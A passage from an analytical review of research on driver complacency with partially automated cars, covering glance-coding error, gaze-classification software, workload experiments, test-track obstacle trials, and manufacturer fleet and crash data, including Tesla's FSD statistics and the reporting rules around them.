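| Sensitivity falls to 0.70 with automation on | 24.5% | 21% | 3.5 points |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.70 in manual driving | 29% | 18% | 11 points |
| Specificity falls to 0.85 with automation on | 36% | 21% | 15 points |

When the error rates are the same in both modes, the measured gap between the modes is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.8 here. The study then understates complacency but gets the direction right. These error rates are not especially high. Two coders who had them and made their mistakes independently would agree on about 87% of the manual frames, with a kappa of 0.62.

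Errors that differ by mode are a more serious problem, and they could plausibly occur. When the automation is steering, a driver may hold a phone near the top of the wheel and read it with small eye movements and a still head. Coders would miss more of these glances, which would lower sensitivity. Specificity could fall if coders see the driver's hands in the lap and assume that lowered eyelids mean a glance at a phone. If drivers really looked away 20% of the time in both modes, a fall in specificity to 0.85 with the automation on would by itself create a gap of 8 percentage points between the modes. Hiding the automation indicators, as Cooper and colleagues did, protects against coders' assumptions but not against a change in how drivers hold their phones.

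Researchers who know the error rates can reverse the calculation:

p = (recorded + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A recorded share of 29% then becomes (0.29 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 30%, the true value. But the correction needs separate error rates for each mode. If sensitivity has fallen to 0.70 with the automation on but the researchers assume 0.85, they will correct the recorded 24.5% to 24.4% and report a gap of 4.4 points, still less than half the true one.

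### Frames nobody can read

Sometimes coders cannot tell where the driver is looking. In the Tesla trial, dark sunglasses and darkness were among the main reasons. Glance data were missing most often in the cases where drivers had ignored the car's reminders for longest. Mueller and colleagues had no usable data for 1,229 of the 3,786 first-stage reminders (32%), 42 of the 72 that escalated (58%) and 11 of the 16 lockouts (69%).

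If unreadable video were no different from the rest, losing it would only reduce precision. But if drivers look at the road 10 percentage points less in the unreadable cases, the 77% recorded before first-stage reminders should be about 74%, and the 62% recorded before escalated ones about 56%. The true difference between the two would then be nearly 18 points, not 15, even though the assumed drop is the same for both.

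The range is much wider without assumptions about the unreadable cases. If drivers in those cases never looked at the road, the overall share looking at the road before first-stage reminders would be about 52%, and if they always did, it would be about 84%. Mueller and colleagues say that including incomplete cases did not substantially change the patterns. That is somewhat reassuring about hands and secondary tasks, which coders could often still see, but it doesn't show where drivers were looking when their eyes were hidden.

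Missing data also left open whether drivers in the trial who looked off the road more before and during a reminder were more likely to let it escalate. Only 30 escalated reminders had complete data. The estimated odds of escalation were 11% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of time spent looking off the road, but the 95% interval ran from 14% lower to 44% higher.

Looking away can make a driver's eyes unreadable, for instance when the driver bends toward the floor or turns to the back seat. Suppose drivers look away 30% of the time with the automation on and 20% with it off. If coders lose 20% of "away" frames and 5% of "on road" frames, and calculate percentages from the rest, the recorded shares are 26.5% and 17.4%, so the gap hardly changes. But if drivers turn further from the camera with the automation on, and coders lose 40% of "away" frames in that mode, its recorded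 share drops to 21.3%. The gap is then less than 4 points, and the study understates complacency.

### Automatic gaze coding

Software can code far more video than people can, and fatigue doesn't affect it, but it must be trained on correctly labeled examples. If people label them by watching faces, as they did for several earlier systems, the software learns their mistakes. Jansen and colleagues argue that such a system can at best match its human coders.

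*Gaze Zone Classification for Driving Studies Using YOLOv8 Image Classification* describes two ways to get labeled gaze data. Researchers can tell drivers where to look in a parked car or a simulator, which makes labeling automatic, but people may look around differently when there is no danger. They can also ask drivers on the road to look somewhere and confirm it aloud, or to aim a head-mounted laser pointer at a target in the cabin.

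Recent work has moved toward real traffic. *SGAP-Gaze* (2026) introduces 373,488 pairs of images, each showing a driver's face and the scene ahead, with labels for the exact point and object the driver was looking at. The images come from only 35 drivers, or about 10,700 pairs per person, so the traffic varies much more than the faces do. Most of the gaze points lie in the middle of the scene. The labels suit research on which car or pedestrian a driver is watching, but they only mark points in the scene ahead, so they cannot describe a look at a phone in the driver's lap.

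*Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) trained its gaze models on three public sets of face images, chosen for large head turns, varied lighting, and indoor and outdoor scenes. It calibrated the system in a simulator, with the screen about a meter from the driver's face, and then tested the whole process on a public set of naturalistic driving recordings.

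*From Laboratory to Road* (2026) measured the error of eye-tracking glasses in traffic. The driver looked at another car's license plate and said aloud which car it was. The researchers calculated the angle between the direction of the plate and the direction the glasses recorded. Manual review left 41 usable looks. Such checks against a known target are rare on the road, but every target was a vehicle outside. The study therefore did not measure the error for looks at laps, phones and screens, which matters most for research on complacency.

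Researchers usually express the accuracy of such systems as an angle, which does not translate directly into coding errors. An error of 5 degrees corresponds to about 9 centimeters on a screen a meter away, and to about 3.5 meters, nearly the width of a lane, at a distance of 40 meters. An error of that size could be small enough to distinguish the road from the driver's lap but too large to show which of two cars the driver was watching. Glances at a phone held just below the line of sight would be hard to distinguish from glances at the road.

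The percentage of frames classified correctly can also mislead. If drivers look at the road 80% of the time, a program that labels every frame "on road" is 80% accurate, but its sensitivity for looking away and its kappa are both zero.

Small errors can also break up long glances. At 30 frames a second, a 2.5-second look at a phone covers 75 frames. If the software mislabels 1% of frames at random, it has a 47% chance of getting all 75 right. One wrong frame near the middle makes one dangerous glance look like two ordinary ones. Smoothing the labels over neighboring frames repairs most of these breaks, but also removes some very short real glances.

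Software applies the same rule in both modes, so expectations about what drivers do when the automation is on don't influence its coding. Its errors can still differ by mode if drivers lean back, rest a hand against the face or hold a phone in a new position when the automation is on. To test for this, researchers could record drivers whose faces were not used to develop the software as they look at known targets in the cabin, with the automation on and off. With 500 independent "away" frames in each mode, they could estimate a sensitivity of 0.85 to within about 3 percentage points. For a driver who looks away 30% of the time, an error of that size would change the recorded share by about 0.9 points.

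## What eyes and hands do not show about attention

Monitoring means noticing what the road and the system are doing and recognizing when to act. Glance data, even when perfectly coded, show only where a driver looks. Researchers who relied on them would misjudge a driver who faces the road without taking in what is on it. They would also misjudge a driver on an empty stretch who checks the traffic, looks at a screen for a second and checks again without missing anything that matters.

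Let *g* be the share of time a driver looks at the road, and *q* the share of that time in which the driver takes in the traffic. The driver then monitors the road for *g* × *q* of the time. Suppose *g* is 80% and *q* is 90% in manual driving, so the driver monitors the road 72% of the time, and *g* falls to 75% with the automation on. If *q* falls to 80%, monitoring drops to 60%, so the 5-point drop in glances understates the 12-point loss of monitoring. If *q* instead rises to 95% because the driver is wary of what the car will do, monitoring drops by less than 1 point, and the drop in glances overstates the loss.

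### Workload on two Utah interstates

Video can show where drivers look but not whether they are paying attention, so a University of Utah team measured mental effort in a study sponsored by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. Thirty people who had never used partial automation each drove one of five models: two Teslas, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan. They drove on I-15, a straight, busy interstate, and I-80, a winding mountain road with fewer lanes, both manually and with the automation on. They repeated the drives after using the car on their commute for six to eight weeks.

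During each drive, a device taped to the driver's forearm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver responded by pressing a button, worn on the index finger, against the steering wheel. In this detection response task, drivers respond more slowly and miss more signals when their minds are busier. They took 354 milliseconds on average to respond in a parked car and 450 on the road.

The researchers also recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes. Theta power, the strength of the signal between 4 and 8 Hz, tends to rise at the front of the head with mental effort. Alpha power, the strength between 8 and 12 Hz, falls at the back of the head when a person is visually engaged. *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles* links alpha power to the brain's suppression of sensory input, so a driver who stares blankly at the road might show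 more of it than one who is scanning traffic.

| Road and session | Response time, manual | Response time, automation on | Difference | Signals answered, manual | Signals answered, automation on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-15, before practice | 431 ms | 476 ms | +45 ms | 97% | 95% |
| I-15, after practice | 419 ms | 439 ms | +20 ms | 98% | 97% |
| I-80, before practice | 435 ms | 483 ms | +48 ms | 96% | 94% |
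| I-80, after practice | 434 ms | 479 ms | +45 ms | 98% | 94% |

*This Is Your Brain on Autopilot 2.0*, a journal article by McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2024), reports that drivers responded more slowly with the automation on in all four comparisons. The researchers had expected faster responses if automation lightened the driver's load. They conclude that drivers may have paid more attention to driving under automation, and that this extra attention declined with practice on the easier road.

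The decline on I-15 could be a reasonable easing of attention rather than complacency. Practiced drivers still responded 20 milliseconds more slowly with the automation on than in manual driving, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater attention.

A slow response also does not show what the driver was thinking about. *Mental workload accumulation effect of mobile phone distraction in L2 autopilot mode* reports that cognitive load consistently slows responses on this task. *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2020), an earlier Utah study, treated the slowing as a sign of effort put into driving, but acknowledged that other studies use the same task to measure distraction. With an experimenter in the car, the extra load most likely comes from supervising the automation, but an unrelated thought, such as planning dinner,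 could slow responses by the same 45 milliseconds.

Hand position may also lengthen responses under automation without any change in attention, because drivers had to press the button against the wheel and a hand resting in the lap has further to move. This explains less well why drivers also missed more signals.

The analysis probably overstates how certain the difference between the roads is. Its models used more than 50,000 individual responses but, like those in the Tesla trial, did not let the effect vary between drivers. The extra delay shrank by 25 milliseconds on I-15 and 3 milliseconds on I-80, a difference of 22 milliseconds. If that difference varied between drivers with a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds, the margin of error with 30 drivers would be ±21 milliseconds.

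Neither brain measure differed significantly between automated and manual driving. This is weak evidence that the modes were alike, at least for alpha power. Alpha power was about four times as high when drivers closed their eyes as when they drove, and it showed a small difference between the two interstates. But it did not differ significantly between driving and sitting in a parked car while doing the detection task. A measure this coarse could easily miss a modest increase in blank staring.

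### More effort and more phone use

On the Utah drives, where workload was higher under automation, an experimenter sat in the car and the driver had a test to perform. Loaned-car trials put drivers in a different situation, so their results can seem to conflict with this finding. In Reagan and colleagues' Volvo study, for example, drivers did more secondary tasks with Pilot Assist on. Supervising the automation may be tiring work that people avoid when they are alone with a phone, but do when someone is watching.

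Experience may also explain part of the difference. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety cautioned that drivers in the 2020 study were relatively new to the technology, had ample training and drove under an investigator's supervision. It added that distraction can increase once the novelty wears off. The shrinking delay on I-15 fits this explanation, while the steady delay on I-80 suggests that a demanding road can keep drivers' mental effort up.

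The choice of manual baseline also matters. Cooper and colleagues filmed the same 30 drivers on their commutes between the two test sessions and told them not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day a week. They could then compare automated driving with manual driving that drivers had chosen and with manual driving that they had been assigned.

With the automation on, drivers texted more and did more secondary tasks overall than when they chose to drive manually. Compared with the no-automation days, only listening to the radio was significantly more common. Drivers also handled their phones more each week, but the researchers found no sign that this trend differed between automated and manual driving. For all secondary tasks combined, the study reports a p-value of 0.03 for a difference in trend, but the F statistic beside it, 1.18, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.3.

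Some of the increase in other trials may therefore come from drivers choosing when to use automation. The Volvo trial compared automated driving only with stretches that drivers chose to drive manually. Cooper and colleagues' design did not completely remove this problem, because they compared automated stretches with whole commutes on the no-automation days. The automated stretches were probably easier, which should have made secondary tasks look more common with the automation on. Even so, the difference was small, though 30 drivers are too few to rule out a moderate increase.

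Mental effort also does not guarantee good supervision. NC State's *How simple prompts can make partially automated cars safer* (2025) reports that drivers in experiments took over most promptly when responding to conversational prompts about driving. When drivers also had a demanding mental task, their performance suffered and the prompts made virtually no difference. A slow response on the detection task could come from a driver who is supervising closely or from one too preoccupied to take over well.

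In surveys, the Utah drivers said they became more comfortable letting their minds wander as they got used to the automation. A coder would usually record a driver whose mind is wandering as having eyes on the road. However, the Utah researchers also cite a 2022 study in which Weaver and colleagues questioned drivers at intervals and found no significant effect of partial automation on reported mind wandering.

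### An obstacle after thirty minutes

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested drivers' monitoring by checking whether they acted when the car did not. They recruited 106 Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing automation. On a test track, each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved and revealed either a stationary balloon car or a filled garbage bag. The driver then had about three seconds to act.

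In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions and no attention reminders, and the XC90 braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven drivers looked away for more than eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. These results are weak evidence about ordinary partial automation, because the researchers described the XC90 as a self-driving car designed to manage the whole drive and told drivers to keep their hands off the wheel.

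The other two experiments are more informative. Their 76 drivers knew that they had to supervise the car, and received reminders if they looked away too much. Sixteen had read a manual about the car's limits and the driver's responsibility. The other 60 had taken a half-hour course that explained that the car would not detect objects on the road. This time the XC90 neither braked nor warned the drivers. Twenty-one of them hit the obstacle (28%, 95% interval about 19% to 39%).

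Most of the drivers who crashed were looking ahead. In the group of 16, all five drivers who hit the bag had their eyes on the path ahead for the whole of the last five seconds. In the group of 60, the reported percentages imply that six of the nine drivers who looked away at least once in that time crashed, compared with ten of the 51 who did not look away. Looking away was therefore strongly associated with crashing, but it did not account for most of the crashes.

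Some of the drivers may have looked toward the obstacle without noticing it. It was briefly visible as the cars came over a crest, and ten of the 21 drivers who crashed had been facing it but said they had not noticed it before the car in front swerved. However, the obstacle was about 200 meters away from the crest, and even an attentive driver could miss a garbage bag at that distance.

Hand position was no better a guide to attention than gaze. Of the 60 trained drivers, 30 had to keep their hands on the wheel, and nine of them crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who could let go. Seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel before the crash. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a crash rate about 16 percentage points lower with the hands-on rule to one 29 points higher, so the rule could still have a useful benefit.

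In the group of 16, all 11 drivers who avoided the bag had grabbed the wheel in the last five seconds, and none of the five who hit it had. Grabbing the wheel was part of the response, so this difference does not show that holding the wheel prevents crashes. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) timed the same 76 drivers' first signs of surprise, hand movements, steering and braking. Drivers who crashed were generally later at every step, and the hands-on rule did not make drivers respond earlier.

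Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers who crashed wrongly expected the car to deal with the obstacle. On a seven-point scale, these drivers rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. However, drivers gave these ratings after the event, when those who had just hit a bag without reacting had a reason to say they had trusted the car.

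Victor and colleagues explain the mistake with a theory from *Great expectations*, by Engström, Bärgman and colleagues. In this theory, the brain continuously predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its prediction errors. A driver who predicts that the car will steer around a bag sees nothing alarming until the car fails to steer. The theory also explains longer glances away, because a driver whose predictions keep coming true has less need to check them. Victor and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation still needs testing.

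### What a staged failure can and cannot show

All 76 drivers faced the same type of failure at the same place, and the researchers knew what each driver should have done. Everyday driving has too few such failures for a comparison like this, so researchers can rarely tell from everyday video when a driver looks attentive but would not act.

The 28% is not an estimate of how often drivers would hit an obstacle on a public road, because the test had no other traffic and a safety driver sat in the back. In the group of 16, five drivers hit the bag, and two of them said they had decided not to intervene. Not counting those two crashes would lower the group's crash rate from 31% to 19%. The test would overstate complacency if drivers relied on the safety driver or saw no danger in hitting a bag, and understate it if having researchers behind them made drivers more alert.

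The test also had no manual baseline. Three seconds is not long, so some drivers might have hit the obstacle even while driving themselves. If 10% would have, automation would account for only 18 of the 28 percentage points. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a driving simulator study, did include manual driving. Its drivers generally looked at hazards about as early in both modes, but with the automation on they acted later and had less time to spare before a collision. This supports the idea that automation can delay action without changing where people look, though these drivers again faced no real danger.

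The XC90's smooth performance may have led drivers to trust it more than they would a less reliable system. But one visible mistake did not prevent the problem. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane for the group of 16, and six drivers did not correct it. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag.

### From glances to complacency

An increase in glances away from the road is evidence of complacency only if drivers look away when they should be watching. Suppose demanding moments make up 20% of a drive. In manual driving, a driver looks away 20% of the time in easy moments and 15% in demanding ones, or 19% overall. With the automation on, the figures are 30% and 5%, or 25% overall. The driver's time looking away rises by 6 points overall, even though it falls by 10 points in demanding moments.

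To tell this driver from a complacent one, researchers need to measure the demand at each glance: the gap to the car ahead, how fast it is closing, the road layout and how often the system fails there. They could then check whether drivers stop looking away as demand rises. The same overall 6-point increase would be much more worrying if it came from the demanding moments.

Conversely, a driver with eyes on the road is not necessarily vigilant. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, examined glances over the 30 minutes before the obstacle appeared. According to Pipkorn and colleagues' summary, three patterns indicated a higher risk of crashing: looking at the path ahead too little, responding slowly to attention reminders, and keeping the gaze unusually fixed on the center of the road. Looking ahead too little was the most common, found in 70% of the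 drivers who crashed. Glance data can therefore be useful, but a measure based only on whether the eyes are on the road would give a driver with a fixed stare an excellent score.

Drivers who are actively watching the road may watch it differently under automation, even though a coder would mark their gaze as "forward" either way. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* found that drivers looked further ahead under automation and followed each point on the road for a shorter time. The paper suggests that people find the car's path harder to predict when they are not steering, and look further ahead to compensate.

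To establish vigilance, researchers need evidence that the driver has noticed something and is ready to act on it. In video of everyday driving, they could measure how quickly the driver moves a hand toward the wheel or a foot toward the brake after brake lights appear ahead. But a driver who has seen the brake lights and rightly expects the system to slow the car may not move at all. The clearest test is to compare how drivers respond to a hazard the system cannot handle with how they respond to the same hazard when driving manually.

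## What manufacturers hold and what researchers can see

To test how drivers respond when the automation reaches its limits, researchers need to know what the automation was doing at the time. The car's computers have that information, and the manufacturer can often collect it over a mobile connection, but outside researchers usually have to reconstruct it.

### Six things a study needs

| Information | Why it matters | Usual workaround | Main error |
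|---|---|---|---|
| Automation state | Separates automated from manual driving | Film the dashboard icons or decode the car's internal network | Manual driving gets mixed in with automated driving |
| Reason for disengagement | Separates a driver's choice from a system failure | Infer it from the pedals and steering | A driver who brakes just before the system gives up appears to have ended the automation by choice |
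| Reminder logic | Shows how much inattention the car tolerates | Test drives and dashboard video | A change in the threshold looks like a change in behavior |
| Driver-camera output | Gives gaze data for a whole fleet | Install separate cameras | Few drivers, who know that researchers are filming them |
| Software version | Separates changes in the driver from changes in the car | Dealer paperwork or the car's settings screen | Undocumented updates, as in the Volvo trial |
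| Miles driven in each mode | Turns counts into rates | Estimate them from recorded trips | The recorded trips may not be typical |

A manufacturer can hold all six items for any car that sends data back to it. Volunteers running openpilot can supply some of them without the manufacturer's help, but not the reminder logic or the reasons behind the system's decisions.

Reagan and colleagues filmed the Volvos' instrument panels and used machine vision to read the icons. When drivers rarely use the automation, misreading even a small share of manual driving can distort the automation data. Group A drove manually for 29.5 hours and with Pilot Assist for 2.6 hours. If the software had misread 2% of the manual driving as Pilot Assist, almost a fifth of the data labeled Pilot Assist would have been manual driving. If the true distraction rates were 20% with Pilot Assist and 10% in manual driving,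 the recorded distraction rate for Pilot Assist would have been about 18%, and the study would have understated complacency by 2 points.

The MIT project recorded messages from the car's internal network. Manufacturers rarely publish what these messages mean, so researchers often have to switch a function on and off and see which values change. They can easily mistake a signal that the system is switched on for one that it is steering. The two look the same until the system stops steering in a curve, when the difference matters most. A software update can also change the messages partway through a study.

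In the openpilot clips, drivers who acted before the system disengaged typically did so less than a tenth of a second earlier, so a delay of that size in either signal could reverse the apparent order of events.

### The Mercedes-Benz test fleet

*How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements* shows what researchers can do with a manufacturer's help. From mid-October 2021 to mid-January 2022, more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars sent records of touchscreen use, driving and gaze over the air. A stereo camera behind the steering wheel tracked the driver's eyes and detected more than 90% of looks at the center touchscreen.

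The researchers divided touchscreen use into sequences, each ending when the driver had not touched the screen for ten seconds. They started with 30,158 sequences and kept 10,139, from 2,755 trips. The largest group they excluded was 16,249 sequences with a passenger in the car, because the passenger might have been using the screen. Of the sequences they kept, 8,655 took place during manual driving, 770 with ACC and 714 with partial automation.

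Average glances at the touchscreen were 12% longer with ACC than in manual driving and 20% longer with partial automation. The odds that a sequence included a glance longer than two seconds were 2.7 times as high with ACC and 3.6 times as high with partial automation. More than half of the increase in average glance length appeared when the car controlled only its speed, so a study that counted ACC as manual driving would have missed much of the effect.

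The cars also recorded speed and steering angle, so the researchers could compare glances with and without partial automation in similar driving. On straight roads, glances were longer with partial automation by 17% at speeds below 50 km/h, 26% between 50 and 100 km/h, and 17% above 100 km/h. The increase is therefore unlikely to come only from drivers using automation on faster, straighter roads, although the records did not include traffic.

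The researchers also conclude that automation makes drivers more likely to use the touchscreen, but their data only show what drivers did once they had started using it, because every sequence began with a touch. For example, the odds that they used the map were 2.3 times as high with partial automation. To find out how often drivers start using the screen, the researchers would also need the hours driven in each mode.

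Partial automation accounted for 7% of the sequences. If it was on for 5% of comparable driving time, drivers used the screen about 44% more often with it than without it. If it was on for 10%, they used the screen about a third less often.

Access to the fleet also meant studying drivers who may differ from ordinary owners. Employees used the company's test cars for test procedures, transfers and leisure. They knew the cars well and held a special license for driving prototypes. They might be better than ordinary owners at choosing when to look away, or more willing to look away, and the study cites earlier research supporting each possibility.

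Privacy rules also prevented the researchers from telling drivers apart. Their analysis accounted for similarities within a trip, but not between trips by the same driver. Suppose keen users of automation glance for 1.4 seconds in every mode and other drivers for 1.2 seconds. If the keen users produce 80% of the automated sequences and 30% of the manual ones, average glances will be 8% longer with the automation on, even though the automation changes nobody's behavior. An anonymous code for each driver would have let the researchers check for this.

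Outsiders cannot check the gaze labels either, because the production camera system could not save video. The researchers posted summary statistics and further model results online, but not the cars' records.

A later data set from the same test fleet covers February 2022 to February 2023. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* uses 27,676 sequences from 7,511 trips to test a computer model of how drivers divide their attention. The model treats looking away as a trade-off, because drivers become less certain of the car's position the longer they look at the screen. Lane centering slows this loss of certainty, so the model predicts longer glances.

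The researchers set the model's parameters using a laboratory experiment and then applied it to the fleet without further tuning. The model correctly predicted that glances would be shorter at higher speeds and longer with lane centering. But its predicted glances were slightly too long with lane centering and slightly too short without it, so it overestimated the effect of automation. The later records strengthen the finding that these drivers look at the screen for longer, but they come from the same kind of company cars and probably from many of the same employees.

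### Tesla's collision figures

Manufacturers also publish their own analyses. According to Electrek, Tesla's public safety page lists one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, its most capable partial automation system. The page's figure for the average US driver is one per 660,000 miles, which makes FSD look eight times as safe.

Most of this difference comes from the choice of comparison. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) also reports one major collision per 855,000 miles for manually driven Teslas without active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, and one per 2.2 million miles for those with them. Compared with the second group, FSD looks 2.4 times as safe.

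Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of analyses supporting its application for European approval, separates collisions by road type. A collision counts as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. The figures below cover North America from January to October 2025. Those with FSD on are for cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, and those with FSD off are for cars with active safety features.

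| Road | FSD miles (millions) | Major collisions with FSD | Rate per million miles, FSD | Rate per million miles, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 | 142 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Arterial | 201 | 29 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Urban collector | 423 | 162 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Local access | 82 | 49 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Across all road types, FSD's major collision rate is 61% lower than the manual rate. But 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. If the manually driven Teslas had covered the same mix of roads as FSD, FSD's rate would be 49% lower than theirs, which is about a twofold advantage rather than an eightfold one.

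Tesla acknowledges much of what its fleet-wide figures do not control for. It says that it cannot adjust them for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, and that readers should not treat the differences as causal. It also says that it spent several months checking the collision data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

Drawing on a Reuters investigation, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal point out in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA that Tesla compares its own airbag crashes with a federal count of crashes in which a vehicle needed towing (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). If only half of the vehicles in the federal count had an airbag deploy, the US average would be one airbag crash per 1.32 million miles, and Tesla's eightfold advantage would fall to fourfold.

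The US average also covers much older cars. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman called the November 2025 version of Tesla's report "marketing puffery". The separate US figures for highways and other roads depend partly on Tesla's own cars, because Tesla found no comparable breakdown in the federal data and divided the national rate using the pattern among its manually driven cars.

These objections badly weaken the eightfold claim. They matter less for the twofold difference, because both figures in that comparison cover airbag crashes in Teslas.

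The senators' objection to the time window applies to both. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds. Suppose 20 of the highway collisions that Tesla counts as manual happened between 5 and 30 seconds after FSD was last on. Counting them as FSD collisions instead would raise FSD's highway rate from 55% of the manual rate to 64%. But a longer window also includes crashes in which the driver took over normally and then made an unrelated mistake, so neither window is right for every crash.

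The senators also warn that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. This loss of reports lowers the crash counts for both modes, but it biases the comparison only if a larger share of crashes goes unreported in one mode than in the other.

Tesla's analysis of lane changes uses a better comparison group, cars whose owners have opted in to FSD. On highways, Tesla counted eight minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million manual ones, about a hundredfold difference in rate. Yet for highway driving as a whole, FSD's minor collision rate was about half the manual rate. The manual lane changes were probably harder in ways the analysis did not capture. Some may have begun with FSD on and become manual when a worried driver took over.

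EVwire (2026) reports that Tesla recorded no FSD collisions in 26.0 million highway miles driven by customers in five European countries between April 10 and July 26, 2026, compared with 88 in 266.8 million manual miles. At the manual rate, FSD would have had about 8.6 collisions, and the probability of none would be about 1 in 5,000. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but differences in drivers and conditions could.

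According to zecar, Tesla considers the comparison like for like because both sets of miles come from the same countries and dates, but the drivers and traffic may still differ. EVwire describes a later update that extends the data to August 24 and covers about 70,000 FSD users.

Even a perfect comparison of collision rates would not measure complacency, because the rate of collisions that drivers fail to prevent depends on both how often the system makes a dangerous mistake and how often the driver misses it. Suppose a system makes one such mistake every 1,000 miles and drivers miss 1% of them, but after an update it makes one every 10,000 miles and drivers miss 5%. The collision rate halves, from one per 100,000 miles to one per 200,000, even though drivers are five times as likely to miss a mistake.

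### What Tesla publishes about attention

Tesla also presents data from its driver-monitoring system as evidence that drivers stay attentive. Of 513 million lane changes with FSD in North America, 2.5% came within seven seconds after an attention reminder from the car, and 0.6% came after a specific request to look at the road.

These percentages depend on how long the car waits before issuing a reminder. If it waits five seconds, a driver who repeatedly looks away for four seconds will never trigger one. Making the system more tolerant would lower the percentages even if drivers behaved the same. Tesla gives no comparable figure for manual lane changes, and notes that the analysis used the North American version of its monitoring system.

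A second analysis, of 28,307 lane changes in Tesla's European engineering cars, does have a manual baseline. It uses gaze data recorded every tenth of a second. For lane changes to the left, drivers made at least one "relevant" check in the five seconds before the car crossed the line in 92.4% of changes with FSD and 90.7% of manual changes. For lane changes to the right, the figures were 91.8% and 81.4%.

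This evidence against complacency is not as strong as Tesla says, because the drivers were engineering operators whose job was to supervise the car. The list of relevant checks also includes the center screen, so a driver choosing a song could count as checking for traffic. Tesla says drives by people who were not trained safety drivers gave consistent results, but it presents those results in a separate document.

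Tesla also reports 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 highway miles with FSD and 1.34 in manual driving. The FSD figure comes from 1.6 million miles, or 0.13% of the highway miles in Tesla's collision analysis, and Tesla does not explain how it chose those miles. If the fatigue detector relies partly on signs such as drifting in the lane, it will miss tired drivers more often when the car is steering.

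The most useful figure for research on complacency would be how much customers look away in ordinary driving with FSD on and off, on the same types of road. Tesla does not publish this figure. The European analysis shows that Tesla's cameras and software can classify gaze in both modes, although collecting such data from customers would raise privacy questions.

### Reporting rules and rights to data

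NHTSA's Standing General Order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if partial automation was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. Since an amendment took effect in June 2025, they have had to report such a crash only if it kills someone, sends someone to a hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Before then, they also had to report crashes in which a vehicle merely needed towing, so a drop in reports after the change is not evidence of safer driving.

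The order does not require manufacturers to report how many cars they have on the road or how far people drive them, so NHTSA has crash counts without mileage. Tesla does not publish the individual records behind the crash rates it releases. Senator Markey's office notes that the order also excludes near-misses and that Tesla regularly redacts details of its crashes as confidential business information. Markey and other senators want NHTSA to require mileage, road type, operating conditions and the data behind public safety claims. NHTSA has described the order as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies.

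UN Regulation 171 governs partial automation in Europe and other places that apply it. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to escalate its warnings if not. Manufacturers must also monitor the system's safety in use and report to the authority that approved it. These reports give regulators information that NHTSA's order does not provide, but the regulation doesn't give researchers a right to see them.

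The rules can also change what a study measures. Tesla asked for exemptions that would let FSD skip reminders to hold the wheel when the camera can see the driver, and start maneuvers even after warning a driver for inattention. Reminder counts would not be comparable between cars with and without such exemptions.

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives people who own or lease a connected product the right to obtain the data it generates and to have the company share them with someone else, such as a university. A researcher could therefore recruit owners and request their cars' records without the manufacturer's cooperation. The company cannot charge nonprofit research organizations more than the cost of providing the data.

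The right belongs to the user, so researchers still depend on volunteers. It covers only data that the company can readily obtain, with protections for trade secrets, and generally excludes inferences made from that data by the company's software. Speed and automation state may well be covered. Coverage of gaze classifications is less certain, and if the car analyzes camera images and immediately deletes them, there is no video to share.

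### Funding and company involvement

Companies have helped produce much of the evidence on complacency, but who paid for a study does not reliably predict its published results. The Mercedes study had a coauthor from the company's software subsidiary and found longer glances with automation. Volvo researchers led the test-track study in which 28% of supervising drivers hit an obstacle. A General Motors employee coauthored the study that found Tesla owners looking away more on city streets.

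Membership in a consortium does not predict a study's results. Car makers, suppliers and insurers support MIT's vehicle research, which produced both the reassuring finding of "functional vigilance" with Autopilot and the later finding that drivers glanced away from the road for longer. IIHS is funded by insurers and has an interest in preventing crashes. It has mostly reported worrying results, but it also published the weak and inconsistent results from the smaller groups in its Volvo trial.

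There is better evidence that companies influence which questions researchers ask. General Motors' interest in the 37 mph threshold in the city-street study is one example. The Mercedes study measured looks at a touchscreen, which the company designs, but not at phones. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements* also concludes that limits on the demands of in-car tasks should vary with the level of automation, which would presumably allow more demanding tasks when automation is on. This conclusion assumes that drivers were equally safe in every mode, which the study did not test.

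None of this reveals studies that companies chose not to publish. Researchers could reduce the risk that a study goes unpublished by registering their analysis before they see a company's data, and by agreeing with the company that it may remove trade secrets but may not block publication.

### Selective release and crash reports

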